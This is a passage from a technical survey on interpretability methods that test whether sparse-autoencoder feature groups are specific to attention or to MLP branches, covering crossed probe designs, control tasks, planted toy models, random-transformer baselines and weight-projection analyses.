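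Jermyn and colleagues tested whether an ordinary autoencoder's features also suit attention. They detached the gradients so that training the decoder, which moved the features between positions, could not change the features themselves. The detached features usually did no better than features trained for the moving task, and they were much harder to interpret. Many attended broadly across the text or had several unrelated meanings.

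The single-head transcoder was the fairer reference for the detached features because each of them could use only one head. This limit alone usually raises a multitoken transcoder's L0 by a factor of two to four at the same error, and it makes its features link seemingly unrelated tokens more often. Using an unrestricted transcoder as the reference would have mixed the effect of this limit with the effect of the features.

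A less formal comparison by the same team shows how hard such matching can be. They moved each autoencoder feature through whichever head moved it most in a given text. Using only one head biased the comparison toward the transcoder, while choosing that head separately for each text biased it toward the autoencoder. The transcoder's features looked somewhat cleaner, but this is only weak evidence because the sizes of the two biases are unknown.

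### Both groups against both targets

A crossed design applies both probes to both feature groups. The groups should have the same width, L0 and amount of training data, and each probe should have the same form and training budget for both groups.

Both groups should also come from the same vectors. The attention-pattern probe needs features from before attention, so those vectors are $x_t$. Features computed from $x_t$ can barely improve on a linear map from $x_t$ itself, so a map from the current token and its position is a more useful baseline for the MLP input. With this baseline, features get no credit for simply identifying the word.

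In this invented example, 1 is a perfect score on either target. The baseline for attention patterns is each head's average pattern, and skill is again the share of the remaining gap that a group closes:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}}$$

| Target | Baseline | Attention group | MLP group | Skill, attention group | Skill, MLP group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
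| Attention patterns | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| MLP input | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

Comparing raw scores across targets is misleading because the baselines differ. Relative to the baselines, the attention group does better on attention patterns than on the MLP input. Its raw scores, 0.62 on patterns and 0.70 on the MLP input, make it look like an MLP group, but the MLP-input baseline is 0.65.

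No single cell settles the question either. The MLP group's skill of 0.46 could mean that its features suit the MLP, or just that it is a better dictionary. A better dictionary should do better on both targets, whereas here each group wins on its own. We can combine the two comparisons into one number, writing $s$ for skill, A for the attention group and M for the MLP group:

$$\Delta=(s_{A,\text{pattern}}-s_{M,\text{pattern}})-(s_{A,\text{input}}-s_{M,\text{input}})\approx 0.14-(-0.31)=0.45$$

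(The second difference is −0.31 before rounding the skills.) $\Delta$ would not change if better training added 0.05 to the attention group's skill on both targets, or if one target became easier by the same amount for both groups.

A large $\Delta$ is not enough on its own, though. If the MLP group's skill on patterns rose from 0.10 to 0.30, $\Delta$ would still be about 0.25, but the attention group would no longer be the better predictor of attention. The difference between the groups on each target should therefore appear alongside $\Delta$. The signs of these two differences are also more robust than their sizes. For example, putting the scores on a logarithmic scale can change $\Delta$ but not which group scores higher on each target.

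The crossing does not correct for the training loss. Two groups trained on the two targets could easily produce this same table.

Matching L0 can be difficult when dictionaries have different architectures. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, faced this problem with features that retain information from earlier tokens. Each feature $j$ has a learned persistence $\lambda_j$, and the decoder reads a running average $h$ instead of the current activation $a$:

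$$h_j^{(t)}=\lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}$$

A feature with $\lambda_j$ near 0 follows the current token, while one with $\lambda_j$ near 1 changes slowly. All the dictionaries in the comparison had 16,384 features, a budget of 20 activations per token and about 500 million training tokens. But old activations remain in the average, so on Pythia-160M the persistent decoder received about 476 non-zero values per token, compared with 19 for an ordinary autoencoder.

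Luo and colleagues then limited every decoder to its 20 largest values. On Pythia-160M, this lowered the variance explained from 93.3% to 92.1% for the persistent autoencoder and from 93.1% to 92.9% for the ordinary one. The gap between the two was wider on Gemma 2 2B, where the persistent autoencoder explained 68.9% and the ordinary one 71.7%. The extra values evidently contributed little to reconstruction, but they might matter more to a probe. A test of feature groups should therefore cut both groups to their $K$ largest values, retrain the probes and plot skill against $K$.

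### Intervals from documents and training seeds

An interval for $\Delta$ should come from resampling whole documents, because tokens in the same document are not independent. The researcher draws documents from the test set with replacement, recalculates the baselines and all four skills, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the $\Delta$ values. Every cell has to use the same draw, because an unusual document tends to affect both groups and part of that effect cancels in the differences.

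This interval was calculated with the dictionaries fixed, although training from another random seed might have produced different features. Luo and colleagues examined sampling variation and the effect of initialisation separately. In a test of whether a model could detect malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's inputs, they calculated intervals from 500 resamples of the agent's recorded runs, keeping the tested feature directions fixed. They also retrained persistent autoencoders from five different starting persistence values, and the median persistence after training stayed between 0.134 and 0.142.

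A claim about a training method needs to be tested on newly trained dictionaries as well as new documents. Suppose five pairs of dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, give $\Delta$ values of 0.38, 0.41, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52. The mean is 0.45, and a standard $t$-interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.52. With thousands of test documents, the interval for a single pair might be only 0.43 to 0.47, which would overstate how repeatable the result is across seeds.

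Resampling seeds first and then documents can account for variation in both, but with only five seeds it tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. The $t$-interval is safer, and five values are few enough to print in full.

### Control tasks and probe capacity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself using control tasks, which replace the real labels with random ones. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to do this for part-of-speech tagging by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabelling the corpus with those tags. "Walk", for example, might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising the tag for each word.

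A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were more selective than small neural networks and about as accurate on part-of-speech tagging. The neural networks were more accurate at predicting grammatical links between words. Changing their design could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy, but dropout, the most popular way to regularise them, often didn't improve selectivity. These results favour the simple probes used for feature groups, since the attention-pattern probe is bilinear and the MLP-input probe is linear.

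Control tasks for these probes need random targets with the same form as the real ones. For attention patterns, each word could get a random query vector and a random key vector, and a softmax over their products would give artificial patterns. For the MLP input, each word could get a random vector of typical length. If a probe fits these targets nearly as well as the real ones, its original score may mostly reflect memorised words.

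Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one tag. The best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unseen words. They recommend control functions instead, which change the representation but keep the real labels.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) gives an example of how control tasks can mislead. Its probe uses prompts to extract part-of-speech tags from a language model, and it reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

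This objection applies especially to sparse dictionaries, because many of their features respond to a single word. Even a weak probe could use such features to look up random labels, so a high control score may result from the features as much as from the probe. Control tasks are therefore more useful for comparing groups. If the MLP group leads by as much on random vectors as on real MLP inputs, its advantage may come from identifying words.

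*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. This total includes the bits needed to learn the probe, so memorising thousands of random labels takes many bits even if the final accuracy is high. The paper argues that this measure needs less tuning of the probe than selectivity does.

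The crossed test should also cover a range of probe capacities. For attention patterns in GPT-2 small, the ranks might be 4, 16, 64 and 256. If one group has an advantage only at rank 4, that would suggest it expresses the patterns in fewer directions. An advantage only at rank 256 would involve interactions that a head of rank 64 cannot compute. For the MLP input, the test can vary the rank of the linear map. Each probe needs its own regularisation, chosen on separate validation documents, or the larger probes may do worse because they overfit.

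### Shuffled features, random dictionaries and raw activations

Shuffling features between documents preserves how often they activate but breaks their connection to the text. Luo and colleagues used this control to test whether past activations help reconstruct later vectors. They took the reconstruction from an ordinary autoencoder and added feature activations from a fixed number of tokens earlier, with one learned weight per feature. Adding activations from the previous token removed 0.89% of the remaining error on Pythia-160M and about 0.40% on Gemma 2 2B.

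The control kept the same target vectors but took the past activations from a mixture of sentences from different documents, and refitted the weights with the same training budget. Refitting matters because weights learned on real activations would probably fail on shuffled ones even if the real context had contributed nothing specific. In the control, the improvement fell slightly below zero, and the average learned weight on Pythia-160M dropped from 0.068 to 0.001. The real context therefore had a small but genuine effect.

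The same control can be applied to an attention-pattern probe by replacing each text's features with those of another text, position by position. After retraining, the probe's skill over the head's average pattern should fall to zero or slightly below. If it stays clearly positive, the test set may share passages with the training set, or the features may contain positional information that the baseline lacks.

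Another control is to shuffle the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state into a model will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than their controls. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

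Freezing part of an autoencoder at random values tests whether the dictionary had to learn its features, which shuffling does not. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder is frozen this way. With either part frozen, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions only modestly less well. Classifiers limited to five features for detecting a property of the text did only 3–8% worse with the frozen versions than with fully trained ones. Autoencoders whose random decoder was allowed small adjustments preserved predictions as well as fully trained standard ReLU autoencoders, and sometimes better.

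Good probe scores are therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful features. For a branch test, the frozen encoder is the more relevant control, because the probes take the encoder's activations as input and learn their own map from them. Each group should have a counterpart with a random encoder and the same width, L0 and training loss. If these counterparts produce the same crossed pattern, the learned features did not cause it.

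To estimate a ceiling for the scores, the researcher trains the same probe on the raw activations, the normalised $x_t$, instead of on features. This ceiling is only approximate, because a dictionary's nonlinear encoder can make some information easier for a simple probe to use. For a head without rotary embeddings, a bilinear probe of rank 64 could in principle reproduce the attention pattern exactly, so a poor score on raw activations would suggest a problem with the probe's training. If raw activations score 0.90 in the invented example above, the attention group closes $0.12/0.40=30\%$ of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, and the MLP group closes 12.5%.

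### Effects built into the encoder

An encoder can create the property under test, as Luo and colleagues' results show. They measured how abruptly features change between tokens, with lower scores meaning smoother features. On Pythia-160M, the slowest 1% of their features scored 0.047, compared with about 0.15 for ordinary autoencoders. But their encoder's running average multiplies every change by $1-\lambda_j$, so slow features are smooth partly by construction. Before averaging, the same features scored 0.206, which is less smooth than the ordinary ones.

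To test whether the memory alone explained their other results, they added it to an ordinary Gemma 2 2B autoencoder after training. They froze the encoder and let each feature learn its own persistence. This version explained 73% of the variance, the same as the persistent autoencoder. They then used a linear classifier to identify the subject of exam questions from the slowest 1% of each autoencoder's features. The classifier scored 0.80 with the persistent autoencoder's features but only 0.55 or 0.56 with the modified one's, depending on the decoder. Guessing scores 0.5. The advantage therefore came from training the features and their memory together.

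### Temporal Feature Analysis

The same issue is harder to resolve for Temporal Feature Analysis, whose dictionary has two parts with different architectures. Lubana, Rager and colleagues designed it in *Priors in Time* (2025) because ordinary autoencoders encode each token separately, even though much of a residual-stream vector is predictable from the preceding text. They found that the vectors of the previous 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's vector.

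The method splits each vector into a predictable part and a novel part. It first encodes every token with a shared dictionary $D$. A learned attention step then compares the current token's code with the codes of earlier tokens and mixes the earlier ones accordingly. For a single head, with $\alpha_{t,s}$ for the attention weights and $v_s$ for the value computed from position $s$, the predictable code is

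$$z_{p,t}=\sum_{s<t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s$$

The weights $\alpha$ belong to the dictionary and are separate from the language model's attention patterns $A$. The method then subtracts the predictable part from the original vector and encodes what remains as an ordinary sparse autoencoder would:

$$z_{n,t}=\mathrm{TopK}\big(D^\top(x_t-Dz_{p,t})\big),\qquad \hat x_t=D(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})$$

Training minimises the error of the combined reconstruction, and only the novel code has to be sparse. The term "predictable" is slightly too strong, because $x_t$ itself supplies the query that selects which earlier tokens to use.

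On Gemma 2 2B, the combined code reconstructed vectors about as well as ordinary autoencoders, but these results from Lubana and colleagues show that its two parts differed sharply. The similarity scores come from stories only, while the other ranges cover stories, web text and code.

| Measure | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reconstruction's length | 74–81% | 20–26% |
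| Normalised squared error when used alone | 0.49–0.57 | 3.84–4.28 |
| Variance explained when used alone | 11–17% | 64–66% |
| Similarity to slow-changing activity in the model | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Similarity to fast-changing activity in the model | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Dictionary elements mainly in use | about 2,000 | about 8,000 |
| Effective number of directions | 20–30 | 390–410 |

Lubana and colleagues also found that tokens from the same event in a story had similar predictable codes, while novel codes mostly reflected individual words. In another experiment, the model read random walks on a grid of nine words and learned which words were neighbours. Replacing one word's predictable part with another's changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words.

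Lubana and colleagues split the residual stream by what context can predict. They do not claim that the predictable part is an attention group or that the novel part is an MLP group, and the residual stream they analysed contains the output of both branches from many earlier layers.

An attention-pattern probe could easily appear to confirm the label even if the model's induction head used other directions to find the same word. Suppose the dictionary's attention step gives "phoned" a high weight at the second "Maria". The predictable code at "Maria" then contains much of the code for "phoned", so a bilinear probe can match the two positions and correctly predict that the head attends to "phoned". The probe can do this because the dictionary's attention step has already found "phoned".

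The dictionary's attention step can also be very large. In the version Luo and colleagues trained, it had about 1.07 billion parameters, over six times as many as Pythia-160M, the language model under study. Limiting the probe to rank 64 does little to limit the capacity of the whole system when the probe's inputs come from a module that large.

A fairer test would first see how well the dictionary's weights predict the model's patterns without any features. For earlier positions, the probe's score could be

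$$\hat S_{t,s}=\ln C_{t,s}+\beta\ln\alpha_{t,s}+z_{p,t}^\top M z_{p,s}$$

where $C$ is the head's average pattern. The current token needs a learned constant in place of $\ln\alpha$, because the dictionary's attention step excludes it. If adding the last term doesn't improve predictions on new documents, the earlier success came from the dictionary's choice of positions. The novel codes should also have the same access to context, for example by passing them through the same weights $\alpha$ before giving them to the probe.

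Matching L0 is not straightforward either. On Pythia-160M, Luo and colleagues counted 2,661 non-zero values per token in the full code and 20 in the novel part. When they kept only the 20 values that contributed most, the variance explained fell from 91.3% to 23.8%. Because the predictable part varies along so few directions, it may be fairer to match the two groups by projecting both onto the same number of directions.

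The MLP-input probe has a different problem, which is that the ranking of the two parts depends on the measure. On Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part has the lower squared error when used alone, but the novel part explains more variance ($R^2$). Computing $R^2$ involves subtracting the average vector, so capturing a large, nearly constant component adds little to the score. The novel part might therefore look like an MLP group on $R^2$ only because it represents what changes from token to token.

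An attention-pattern probe might also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Lubana and colleagues warn that their single layer of attention may limit which relationships the predictable part can capture. When they trained a version with only the predictable part, its squared error was 0.34 to 0.38, compared with 0.14 to 0.15 for the full method. Its codes still showed the events in stories, but less clearly. The contents of the predictable part therefore depend partly on the novel part being trained with it.

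The two parts compete during training. The novel part dominates at first, and the predictable part normally takes over later. In some runs, the novel part suddenly became dominant again and left the predictable part useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama, where changing how the novel code enforces sparsity solved the problem. In a Llama layer about 81% of the way through the model, the predictable part never dominated. Lubana and colleagues suggest using separate losses for the two parts to end the competition. Without that change, a crossed test needs several trained dictionaries per layer, because the division between the groups partly depends on the training run.

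## Tests where the right answer is known

A carefully controlled probe test can still give the wrong result. In an ordinary language model, nobody would notice the error, because nobody knows which branch uses which feature. In a planted model, the builder decides in advance which features each branch uses, so researchers can run the probes as if they didn't know the answer, then check how often the results are wrong.

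A test gives a false positive when it labels a feature group branch-specific and the group isn't, and a false negative when it misses a real division. Suppose a test confirms 80% of real divisions and 10% of spurious ones (invented figures). If 20 out of 100 claimed divisions are real, the test confirms 16 real and 8 spurious divisions, so a third of its confirmations are wrong. If 50 are real, it confirms 40 real and 5 spurious divisions, so a ninth are wrong. A positive result on a real model is hard to interpret without knowing the test's false-positive and false-negative rates.

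### Five heads squeezed into two

The best-known planted model of attention comes from a short research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The note is about attention superposition, the idea that a model may have more attention-related features than heads and spread each feature over several heads.

The researchers started with five "true" heads, each with a fixed random matrix $W^i$ that determines what information the head moves. For every training example, they filled the residual stream $X$ with random numbers and drew a random attention pattern $A^i$ for each head. The matrices and the patterns were highly sparse. The target output was $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_i A^i X W^i)$.

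The trained model had only two heads. It learned a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns, which mixed the five patterns into two and the five $W^i$ into two. Multiplying this out shows what the model computes:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i,j}(M^\top M)_{ij}\,A^i X W^j\Big)$$

A perfect copy would need $M^\top M$ to be the identity matrix, but with two heads its rank is at most 2. Some cross terms therefore remain, in which one head's pattern moves another head's information. When patterns and matrices are sparse, these terms are often zero, so the mixing causes little error. This is consistent with the note's finding that superposition tended to disappear when the $W^i$ were dense.

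The researchers plotted each planted head's column of $M$ as a point in the plane. The arrangement closely resembled the geometry in earlier toy models of superposition. They did not test whether a dictionary could separate the five heads again. Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

If real models do this, an individual head is the wrong unit for an attention-pattern probe, because its pattern is a mixture. He et al. designed their sparse replacement for attention layers with this in mind. It has thousands of heads, but only a few are active at a time, and each head writes along a single direction. However, the ordinary models they study have no planted list to compare those heads with.

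The toy model can't test either probe as it stands. Its attention patterns are random inputs, so nothing in the residual stream predicts them, and the model has no MLP.

### Planting what a head reads

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, provide the missing part for attention. Their toy model represents each token as a sum of feature directions, and an attention head learns to respond to chosen pairs of features. For a query token with feature strengths $f^{(r)}$ and a key token with strengths $f^{(s)}$, the target score is

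$$\ell(r,s)=\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,f^{(r)}_i f^{(s)}_j$$

The researchers set $T$ by hand, so they know which features the head should use. The model learns the feature directions and the head's weights together, with one loss for recovering the feature strengths and another for matching the target attention pattern.

In the simplest case, 20 features shared 10 dimensions and the head had to respond to one pair of features. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of paired directions, here one for the query and one for the key, each with a strength called its singular value. After training, $W_Q^\top W_K$ had one large singular value, and its two directions matched the two features the head had to respond to. Those features had become orthogonal to all the others. The directions also matched the features when the head had to respond to 20 pairs among 100 features in 50 dimensions.

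The target score has the same form as the bilinear term $f_t^\top M f_s$ in the attention-pattern probe, so this model is a good check on the probe's design. In the 20-pair version, $T$ has rank 20. A rank-20 probe given the true feature strengths can therefore reproduce the target patterns exactly, and a poor score would mean its training failed. A diagonal probe would do badly even with perfect features, because $T$ links each feature to a different one.

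### A proposal for scoring both probes

No published planted model seems to test both probes, but such a model could combine this kind of head with an MLP whose inputs are also known. The design below is a proposal with illustrative numbers.

Let 40 features with equal variance vary independently along orthogonal directions. Ten affect only attention patterns, ten affect only the MLP, ten affect both and ten affect neither. The MLP's first matrix multiplies the 20 features it reads by the same amount and all the others by zero. Ignoring normalisation and what the head adds to the stream, the scores follow directly:

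| Planted group | Skill on attention patterns | Plain $R^2$ on the MLP input | $R^2$ weighted by the MLP's first matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | above 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| MLP only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | above 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The plain MLP-input probe gives every group the same score, including the one that nothing reads. This is because it measures only a group's share of the input's variance, which is a quarter for each group. The crossed score $\Delta$ would still be positive for the attention-only and MLP-only groups, but only because of the attention-pattern probe. A researcher who looked only at $\Delta$ could wrongly believe that both halves of the claim had passed.

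Estimating error rates requires many such models. One could build 200 with a real division and 200 in which the groups are random mixtures of all four kinds of feature, then apply the same decision rule to each. If the rule confirms a division in 10 of the 200 random cases, the estimated false-positive rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%.

The models should also include difficult cases. For instance, a feature that no branch reads could always be active together with one that the head reads. The attention-pattern probe would then wrongly indicate that the head reads both, and more data would not correct the mistake. Another set of models should have more features than dimensions. A branch can then read a feature to varying degrees, so the builder has to decide how strong the reading must be to count as use before looking at the scores.

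Running the probes on both the planted activations and those of a dictionary trained on the vectors is also useful. If only the second run fails, the dictionary is at fault. A synthetic test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that this could happen often. The test planted 3,200 features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active per sample, and gave each dictionary the correct number of features and the correct L0. When some features were much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the planted features and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

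A dictionary that reconstructs activations well could still lack a rare feature, such as the one for a repeated name. If attention relied on rarer features than the MLP did, most of the missing features would be in the attention group.

### A reference dictionary for one task

Planted models avoid the complexity of real language. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) instead uses a real model, GPT-2 small, and a task that earlier research has explained in detail. In this task, indirect object identification, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The earlier research traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal to avoid it, and a third group copies the remaining name.

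Three attributes describe each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John) and which of the two names comes first. Makelov and colleagues build one feature for each value of each attribute by averaging. If $a(p)$ is an internal vector for prompt $p$, the feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}}=\mathbb E\big[a(p)\mid \text{IO}(p)=\text{Mary}\big]-\mathbb E\big[a(p)\big]$$

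Adding the overall average to the three features that apply to a sentence gives a reconstruction of $a(p)$. The dictionary is called supervised because it is built using the labels. It serves as a standard for autoencoders, which don't have the labels.

The first test replaces the circuit's internal vectors with their reconstructions and checks whether the model still assigns the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. It also removes the reconstructions, keeping only the reconstruction errors, to check whether this difference disappears. The second test edits one attribute, for example by subtracting the "Mary" feature and adding the one for another name. It then compares the model's next-word prediction with the prediction it makes when given the internal vector from a sentence that contains the new name. The third test checks whether individual features correspond to recognisable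 attributes, and whether these interpretations agree with the features' effects on the model.

The supervised dictionary did well on all three tests, though it passes the interpretability test partly because of how it was built. In an earlier version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues (2024) reported that the dictionary's edits agreed with the real substitutions more than 80% of the time. Standard autoencoders trained on the task's sentences preserved performance well but were markedly worse at editing, and those trained on general web text did worse on both. The researchers concluded in that version that autoencoders fell short of the supervised dictionary. The 2025 version added newer types of autoencoder, and some of these edited about as well as the supervised features when trained on the task's sentences.

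Autoencoders with random, frozen decoders did much worse at editing than trained ones. A test tied to a known mechanism may therefore distinguish learned features from random directions more clearly than the general-purpose scores discussed earlier.

The study also found that a dictionary can miss a feature that attention uses. The queries of one name-copying head contain both the indirect object's name and the subject's name, and removing either changes the model's preference by a similar amount. At the best sparsity setting, the autoencoders had a reasonably matching feature for 81–85% of the indirect objects but only 5–10% of the subjects. The indirect-object features were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, more subject features appeared. A probe using the original dictionary could easily produce a false negative for the subject's name.

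For attention, the right answer on this task is nearly known. Makelov and colleagues split the heads' attention scores into interactions between pairs of supervised features. Many interactions were near zero, and the few large ones were those expected from the known circuit. An attention-pattern probe on the same features should therefore recover these pairs. But the circuit contains only attention heads, so it doesn't show which features the MLPs read.

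The method also depends on a rigid sentence template and on people choosing the right attributes beforehand. Two small trials outside the main task had mixed results. In one, GPT-2 small had to complete a year so that it came after an earlier one. Swapping two autoencoder features matched the correct edit 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. In the other, a model trained on children's stories had to recall an animal and a sport, and even swapping eight features did not reproduce the full effect of a supervised edit.

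### Models with the branches fixed by design

Another approach is to build the known answer into a transformer. *Tracr* (2023) compiles human-readable programs into transformer weights, so the purpose of each component is known. *InterpBench* (2024) trains 85 somewhat more realistic transformers to follow circuits compiled this way, and one more to follow a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. These circuits are made up of whole attention heads and MLPs, so we know which branch performs each step, but anyone testing features would still have to work out which directions each branch reads.

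Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, change the architecture itself. They split the residual stream $x$ into a token stream, which starts as the token embeddings, and a context stream, which starts at zero. In their default version, layer $\ell$ updates the two separately:

$$x^{\text{tok}}_{\ell+1}=x^{\text{tok}}_\ell+\mathrm{Attn}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell),\,x^{\text{tok}}_\ell\big),\qquad x^{\text{ctx}}_{\ell+1}=x^{\text{ctx}}_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_\ell)\big)$$

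Here $x_\ell=x^{\text{tok}}_\ell+x^{\text{ctx}}_\ell$. Only attention can write to the token stream and only the MLP can write to the context stream, so we can tell which branch wrote a change by which stream changed.

Splitting the stream raised validation loss by about 3%, from 2.58 to 2.67, in a language model trained on grade-school teaching materials. The abstract's figures of 2.5% and 8% are for a separate restriction on how heads exchange information. The models have only about 29 million parameters, and Kerce and Fox warn that the performance penalties may grow with scale.

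Each branch writes to a fixed place, but attention computes its queries and keys from the combined stream and the MLP reads that stream too, so either branch can use features that the other wrote. The branches also run in parallel, as in Pythia, so the MLP-input probe can't separate them.

In this design, heads take their values only from the token stream, so they can't copy anything directly from the context stream. Attention can use a feature in the context stream only to decide where to attend, or through the scale set by normalisation. An attention-pattern probe therefore covers nearly all the ways attention could use these features, which is not true in an ordinary transformer.

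Kerce and Fox also removed each stream from a trained model. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream, which they interpret as evidence that the streams have separate functions. But the token stream also contains the original word embeddings, so removing it deletes far more than attention's contribution.

The variant recommended for interpretability keeps the original embeddings in the token stream and puts everything the model computes into the context stream. This makes the source of each copied word clearer but mixes the two branches' outputs again, so a test of which branch a feature belongs to would need the default version.

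### Transformers that have learned nothing

A test should detect the divisions built into planted models. Randomly initialised transformers are a realistic setting with no learned division, so a positive result there must come from something else. This control randomises the language model itself, unlike the random dictionaries discussed earlier, which randomise the tool used to study it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with untrained ones and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They rated written explanations of the features with an automated test similar to the detection score described earlier,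 but applied to marked tokens instead of whole passages.

In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random transformers as for the trained ones, and reconstruction metrics were broadly similar. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, and the explanations then scored close to chance. The autoencoders evidently needed some consistent structure in the input, but not a trained model.

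Because Pythia's layers are parallel, good reconstruction of the residual stream in a random Pythia model should also produce a good score on the MLP-input probe, even though the MLP has learned nothing. These results don't support a similar inference about attention patterns, because Heap and colleagues did not try to predict them.

The study did find one clear difference, which is that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve or even strengthen. Toy experiments gave some support to both explanations but did not decide between them. The researchers conclude that good average scores don't prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models,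 but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

Researchers could repeat the whole branch test on a randomised model, including training the feature groups. If the attention group still predicts attention patterns better and the MLP group still predicts MLP inputs better, the training losses or the architecture must be producing the result. The random weights should have the same scale as the trained ones. Otherwise, the attention patterns might be almost uniform, leaving almost no variation for the probe to predict.

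### How far the results carry over

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) warns that findings on Tracr's synthetic transformers may not generalise to naturally trained ones. The random-transformer study illustrates this problem. Bricken and colleagues had found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap between trained and random transformers in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. A researcher who had validated the metric only on small models would have trusted it too much on large ones.

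We can check whether a toy model is relevant by testing one of its predictions in an ordinary model. Franco and colleagues reasoned that if a head's singular directions match its features, only a few of those directions should explain why it attends to a particular token. They examined heads in Pythia-160M that earlier work had linked to the indirect-object task. By the end of training, one to four pairs of directions were typically enough to explain why a head preferred one token over the alternatives. When they randomly rotated the directions but kept their strengths, this concentration did not develop. Most of the heads they examined in GPT-2 showed similar concentration.

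This is reasonable evidence that the toy model captures something about real heads, but it doesn't show that the directions are the model's true features. The main experiments also use a single head with no more relevant features than dimensions. Real heads may handle many more features, and real features are less evenly spread. When Franco and colleagues made the toy features about as uneven as those they measured in GPT-2, the average match was still above 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

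Failures on planted models should generalize to language models better than successes do. If a probe can't identify the right branch in a model with 40 independent, orthogonal features, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, where features overlap and often occur together. Passing shows only that the probe works when features are as simple as the planted ones. Error rates on planted models are probably lower than they would be on real models, and none of these studies shows by how much.

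## Evidence from weights and interventions

A feature can predict an attention pattern even if no head reads it, because it may occur alongside a feature that a head does read. Showing that a branch uses a feature requires evidence that the model's weights respond to the feature's direction and that the output changes when the feature is missing.

### Projecting a feature through a head's weights

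Liu and Deng start from the decoder directions $d_i$ that an autoencoder's features write into the residual stream after a given layer. For each head in the next layer, they calculate

$$q_i = W_Q\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i),\qquad k_j = W_K\,\mathrm{LN}(d_j),\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $q_i$ is called the query participation of feature $i$, and $k_j$ is called the key participation of feature $j$. The number $s_{ij}$ is roughly the attention score the head would compute if the querying token contained only feature $i$ and the other token only feature $j$. In an induction head, for example, a repeated-name feature should have a high score with a feature that means "this token follows a name".

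Because attention scores compete within a row, Liu and Deng also simulate the competition. They apply a softmax to each row of $s$, as if every feature in the dictionary were a token that feature $i$ could attend to:

$$\tilde A_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}$$

A feature counts as a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest weights sum to more than 0.95. It counts as a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it an average weight above 0.25. The table shows the average share of each layer's features that qualify, along with the shares under much looser thresholds.

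| Model | Query specialists (0.95) | Looser (0.25) | Key hubs (0.25) | Looser (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 39.54% | 68.98% | 2.90% | 14.16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.82% | 79.73% | 6.15% | 27.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.75% | 28.83% | 0.85% | 3.57% |

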